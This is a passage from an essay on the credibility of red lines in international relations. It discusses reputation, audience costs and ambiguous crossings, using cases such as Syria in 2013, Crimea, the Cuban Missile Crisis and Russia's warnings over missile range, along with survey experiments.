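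In *Fighting for Credibility*, Harvey and Mitton (2016) argue that Press and Mercer refuted a theory nobody holds, that past conduct alone decides whether a threat is credible. In their account, a credible threat also needs a clear demand, an evident commitment and the means to carry it out. *Selling Schelling Short* adds that reputation matters most when the same two states expect to face each other again, or when a third state faces a very similar crisis. By that test, reputation should matter a good deal between the United States and Iran, which have been in dispute over enrichment for more than twenty years.

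In their review *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2020) say that newer books have moved the field towards agreement that reputation matters under some conditions. They think the field still lacks a full explanation of how observers reach their conclusions.

Those conclusions may differ between audiences. Duck of Minerva's *Will Afghanistan Hurt U.S. Credibility?* recounts that after the United States left Afghanistan in 2021, many commentators expected its allies to lose faith in it, while others cited research finding that backing down does no harm. In work presented by the Cato Institute, Joshua Byun uses survey data to argue that a country can be credible without a reputation for resolve.

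Fighting to protect a reputation can also backfire. *Dovish Reputation Theory* argues that a war can leave a country weary, and that foreign governments notice this and expect less resolve from it next time. The theory draws support from survey experiments, including one on British members of parliament, and from case studies of the First World War and the first Iraq war.

Backing down seems to affect later challenges, contrary to what the sceptics claim, but they are probably right that power and interests usually matter more.

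### Did Syria lead to Crimea?

Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in early 2014, about six months after President Obama held back from striking Syria. Senator John McCain blamed Obama's "feckless" foreign policy, and several columnists wrote that President Vladimir Putin had concluded from Syria that Obama would not stand up to him. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain disputes this kind of argument in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. In her study of crises since the Second World War, American threats succeeded no more often when the United States had carried out its earlier ones.

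Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's figures only weakly support the claim about Crimea. Bystanders do seem to react when a country yields. But the dispute over Syria was not about territory, and yielding over non-territorial matters had a much smaller effect on later territorial challenges, one that fell just short of statistical significance. The figures also cover challenges to the country that yielded, whereas Russia attacked Ukraine, which the United States had no treaty obligation to defend. It is also doubtful that Obama yielded at all, since Syria handed over its declared chemical weapons.

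Harvey and Mitton count that deal as a success for American threats, and think that earlier American wars against Iraq helped make the threat believable. The weapons that inspectors found in 2026 make the success look smaller. But the episode also supports the sceptics, because leaving earlier crossings unpunished had evidently not destroyed American credibility. By Harvey and Mitton's count, the United States had failed to respond to eleven earlier chemical attacks, and Assad and Putin still took its threat seriously in September 2013.

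The best evidence of damage comes from surveys. For the 2018 working paper *Are Red Lines Red Herrings?*, Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Keren Yarhi-Milo asked foreign decision-makers, foreign publics and American scholars about the reputational effects of Crimea and the Syrian war. The answers suggest that American scholars may have underestimated how much reputation the United States lost by backing down, but they do not show that the loss influenced Putin's actions.

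Russia's interests in Ukraine are enough to explain its seizure of Crimea. Putin has said that he gave the order to begin taking Crimea on the morning of 23 February 2014, after a night dealing with the fall of Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych. That account could be self-serving, but Russia also had a major naval base in Crimea and had just lost a friendly government in Kyiv. Obama later pointed out that Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, when the United States had more than 100,000 troops in Iraq and nobody could have doubted its willingness to use force. Obama's backing down over Syria may have made Putin a little more confident, but no public document shows that it did.

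### Bargaining after a crossing in Cuba

After a violator crosses a red line, the enforcer may have better options than punishing the violation or letting it pass. Declassified records of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which involved eleven red lines, suggest that a violator fears retaliation most just after it crosses. The enforcer can then offer to hold back in return for a concession, but only for a short time, because the fear fades.

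In September 1962 President John F. Kennedy warned the Soviet Union not to put offensive missiles in Cuba. American aircraft photographed missile sites there on 14 October. Kennedy blockaded the island instead of bombing the sites, demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles, and eventually offered not to invade Cuba and, in secret, to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

On 27 October a Soviet crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane, killing its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had planned to answer such an attack by bombing the launch site, but Kennedy held off. That evening his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that the pressure to shoot back was growing and time was short. Khrushchev agreed the next day to remove the missiles.

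Some crossings led to no bargain. Kennedy had also warned against organised Soviet combat forces in Cuba, but the Soviet Union eventually stationed about 41,000 troops there. Most later left, mainly because Moscow's relations with Fidel Castro had worsened.

The Cuban missile crisis is only one case, and it took place under fear of nuclear war, so it is weak evidence for a general pattern. But Syria's disarmament fits the same pattern, since Assad accepted Russia's proposal within three weeks of the attack on Ghouta. If the pattern is real, quantities that change smoothly are even harder to limit, because the enforcer can use the period after a crossing only if both sides know when it began. Photographs established that date in Cuba, but there was no similar date as Iran's breakout time shrank.

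The same records suggest that an enforcer often does best with a clear demand and a vague punishment. The target then knows where the line is, and the enforcer can choose a response to suit the occasion. Threats of economic sanctions between 1971 and 2000 fit this advice fairly well, since 74 percent were specific about the demand and only 47 percent about the consequences. Those with specific demands succeeded more often than the rest.

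### Russia's warnings over missile range

Russia has drawn red lines over Ukraine on both a yes-or-no matter and a continuous quantity. Shortly before invading in 2022, it issued an ultimatum against Ukraine joining NATO (DW, *Political 'red lines'*, 2024). Its later warnings to Ukraine's suppliers concerned the range of their weapons. In June 2022 Putin threatened to strike new targets if the West sent longer-range missiles. That September, Russia's foreign ministry said such missiles would cross a red line and make the United States a party to the conflict.

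| Date | American step | Range (km) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Sent guided rockets | About 80 |
| October 2023 | Ukraine first used the shorter-range ATACMS missile | About 165 |
| Spring 2024 | Sent longer-range ATACMS | About 300 |
| May 2024 | Let Ukraine fire the rockets at targets just inside Russia | About 80 |
| November 2024 | Let Ukraine fire ATACMS into Russia | About 300 |

Britain had sent cruise missiles with a range of more than 250 kilometres in May 2023. Russia never attacked a supplier's territory in response to any of these steps. In September 2024 Putin said that helping Ukraine fire long-range missiles into Russia would put NATO countries at war with it. When the United States allowed such strikes two months later, Putin loosened Russia's official policy on using nuclear weapons, and Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro but did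 not attack the countries it had warned.

Nigel Gould-Davies, a former British diplomat, argued in the New York Times in January 2023 that Putin had no red lines. In his view, the limits a state will accept are seldom fixed, and asking where they lie invites the other side to bluff. The Ron Paul Institute's *Are There Any US Red Lines?* (2023), a commentary from an American group that opposes foreign intervention, objected that President Joe Biden was right to withhold longer-range missiles for fear of a severe Russian reaction.

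Events so far have supported Gould-Davies's view, since Ukraine received the missiles and the feared attack on NATO did not come. But the warnings probably worked for a time, because Ukraine waited more than two years for permission to fire 300-kilometre missiles into Russia. The steps may also have been safe partly because they were small, so that Washington could see how Russia reacted to each one and Russia had little reason to start a wider war. In October 2025 the United States considered a much larger step, sending Tomahawk cruise missiles with a range of about 1,600 kilometres. Putin warned of "a qualitatively new stage of escalation", and President Trump did not send them that autumn, though he had other reasons to refuse, including limited American stocks.

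### How a public threat could bind a leader

Backing down also carries an audience cost, the penalty a leader faces at home for making a public threat and not carrying it out. A Modern War Institute article uses audience costs to explain both what makes a red line credible and what happens to a state that fails to enforce one.

The idea comes from *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994), which models a crisis as a contest of endurance. At every moment each leader can attack, back down or escalate, and backing down does more political damage the longer the public confrontation goes on. A leader who is bluffing will want to back down early, while the damage is small. A leader who stays in is therefore less likely to be bluffing, and the other side can learn this without a war.

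Suppose that punishing a crossing would leave a leader 10 units worse off than ignoring it. If voters don't know about the threat, it is a bluff. But if ignoring the crossing would also lose the leader 20 units of support at home, punishing becomes the better choice, and a target that knows this should stay behind the line. The leader can lose support this way only if the threat is public. Reagan put the 5 percent limit on Pakistan's enrichment in a secret letter, so voters could not hold him to it.

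High audience costs may also encourage leaders to start disputes. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) estimates these costs for 125 countries by finding the values that best fit the record of disputes between them. Countries with higher costs start disputes more readily because their leaders can commit to standing firm, which puts pressure on the other side to back down.

### Testing audience costs on voters

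Michael Tomz tested for audience costs directly in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). About 1,100 American adults read a story in which one country sent its army to take over another. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In the other, the president threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both versions, so only the threat differed. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. In additional versions, it tended to be higher still if the president had escalated further before backing down. *Audience Costs Among the British Public* found a similar effect, of varying size, among 2,235 people in Britain.

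It is less clear what these people were punishing. *Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger, 2016) distinguishes disliking a leader's inconsistency from disliking the threat itself. Separating the two requires a third version, in which the president makes the threat and carries it out. The figures below are invented.

| What the president does | Approval |
|---|---|
| Stays out | 60 percent |
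| Threatens and carries it out | 52 percent |
| Threatens and backs down | 44 percent |

Tomz's method would give an audience cost of 16 points here. But the president loses 8 of those points by making the threat and will not regain them by carrying it out, so only the other 8 give the president a reason to follow through. Kertzer and Brutger conclude that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency. Nomikos and Sambanis (2019), in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?*, also doubt that those experiments showed voters defending the nation's honour. They suggest that an empty threat may simply make a leader look incompetent.

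Short, abstract stories may also exaggerate the effect. When Kertzer and colleagues repeated several well-known survey experiments, adding detail to the stories made the effects smaller, and real crises are full of detail. In another of their studies, members of Israel's parliament and samples of the public in four democracies rated democracies' conduct higher in wars than in crises. That fits poorly with Fearon's theory, in which audience costs should help democracies most in crises.

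### Do real leaders pay?

Historians have found much less evidence of audience costs than the experiments suggest. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), looked for these costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders avoided threats that would clearly commit them. Voters cared more about the policy than about whether it matched the leader's words, and those who cared about national honour did so whether or not the leader had made a threat. Authoritarian opponents did not seem to think audience costs constrained democratic leaders. Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after studying about a dozen crises between great powers.

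Defenders of the theory answer that leaders who fear audience costs will avoid making threats they might have to drop, so historians should seldom see a leader punished for backing down. This is a good explanation for why such cases are rare. But if the mechanism were common, opposing governments' records should sometimes show that they gave way because they thought a democratic leader could no longer retreat, and Trachtenberg found little sign of this.

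Polls about Syria in 2013 mostly fit Snyder and Borghard's account. In early September, 63 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they opposed air strikes, and 28 percent were in favour. The following week, 67 percent approved of Obama's decision to delay the strikes and try diplomacy. Most Americans had not wanted him to carry out the threat, so they had little reason to punish him for dropping it.

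The polls don't isolate the effect of backing down, because Obama had obtained a disarmament offer in the meantime, and nobody knows how popular he would have been if he had never mentioned a red line. He said in 2016 that he had known the pause would hurt him politically. He paused anyway, so the damage he expected was too small to hold him to his threat.

### When nobody is sure the line was crossed

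In nearly all of this research, the condition for carrying out the threat has clearly been met. In Tomz's scenario, for example, the invaders took over the whole country. When a red line is set on a continuous quantity, a leader can often say that the line still holds, because the excess is tiny, the measurement is uncertain or the words meant something else.

In March 2024 Biden called an Israeli ground offensive in the Gazan city of Rafah a red line, though he added in the same interview that he would never abandon Israel. Israeli forces entered the city's outskirts in May and had tanks in its centre by the end of the month. Biden had held back one shipment of large bombs, but the White House said the Israeli advance was not yet a "major ground operation", so its policy did not change. Biden never had to announce that he was dropping his threat, because whether an operation is "major" is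 a matter of degree.

The effect on audience costs is easy to add to the earlier example. Let A be the support a leader loses if every voter accepts that the threat has come due, q the share who do accept it, and F the amount by which punishing leaves the leader worse off. The leader carries out the threat only if

qA > F

With A at 20 and F at 10, punishing is worthwhile only if more than half the voters are convinced that the line was crossed. A jump from 5 to 90 percent enrichment would convince nearly everyone. A rise to 5.5 percent might convince one voter in five, so the leader would lose only 4 units by backing down. The target can work this out in advance. The same public threat may therefore deter a large crossing but not a small one, even if the leader meant it. A smaller punishment would help here too, because with F at 2, even a rise to 5.5 percent would be worth punishing.

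No published study seems to test this directly. The surveys in *Are Red Lines Red Herrings?* were about the reputations of real countries after Crimea and Syria, and did not compare clear crossings with blurred ones.

The closest experiment varied how vague the threatened punishment was, not how vague the red line was. In it, 1,001 American adults read about an imaginary president facing a North Korean chemical attack. In one version the president made no threat, in another he threatened an "absolutely overwhelming and devastating" response, and in a third he explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons. North Korea then attacked a Japanese island, killing 1,400 civilians and 650 American troops. When the president responded without nuclear weapons, people who had read the vague threat approved of him about as much as those who had read no threat. Approval was significantly lower among those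 who had read the explicit threat. In a follow-up, people thought nuclear use about as likely after either threat, so they had not simply missed the nuclear hint in the vague one. They seem to have felt that the vague threat left the president free to choose his response.

Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz reported in 2012 that a president who backs down loses less approval if he says that new information changed his mind. A disputed measurement gives a leader that excuse. Erik Lin-Greenberg found in 2019 that leaders also lose less approval if they replace the threatened action with a milder one, much as Obama did when he answered Syria's early gas attacks with aid to the rebels.

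An experiment could easily test small or disputed crossings properly. All participants would read that a president had threatened to bomb a country if it enriched uranium beyond 5 percent. Some would then read that the country had reached 5.5 percent, others 20 or 90, and half of each group would also read that inspectors disagreed about the figure. The president would do nothing in every version, so the differences in approval would show how quickly the audience cost falls as the crossing gets smaller or less certain.

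Doubt about whether a red line was crossed probably protects a leader at home better than it protects the country's reputation abroad. Voters depend on their government and the press to learn what happened, but the target knows what it did. Zia knew whether Pakistan had enriched uranium past 5 percent, and he could see that Washington knew a good deal and kept sending aid. Other countries fall somewhere in between, since they may accept the enforcer's excuse or may not know that the line was crossed. The target is also the country most likely to test the enforcer again. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found a larger rise in later challenges when they included the country that had won the concession than when they left it out.

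A leader who wants a public threat to bind him can let someone else announce when the limit has been crossed. If inspectors publish a figure every three months, and the leader has said in advance that he will accept it, he has less room to deny a breach. The Pressler Amendment's yearly certificates worked in a similar way, but presidents kept signing them, which suggests that even a formal duty to state the facts only loosely binds a leader who badly wants to avoid imposing the punishment.
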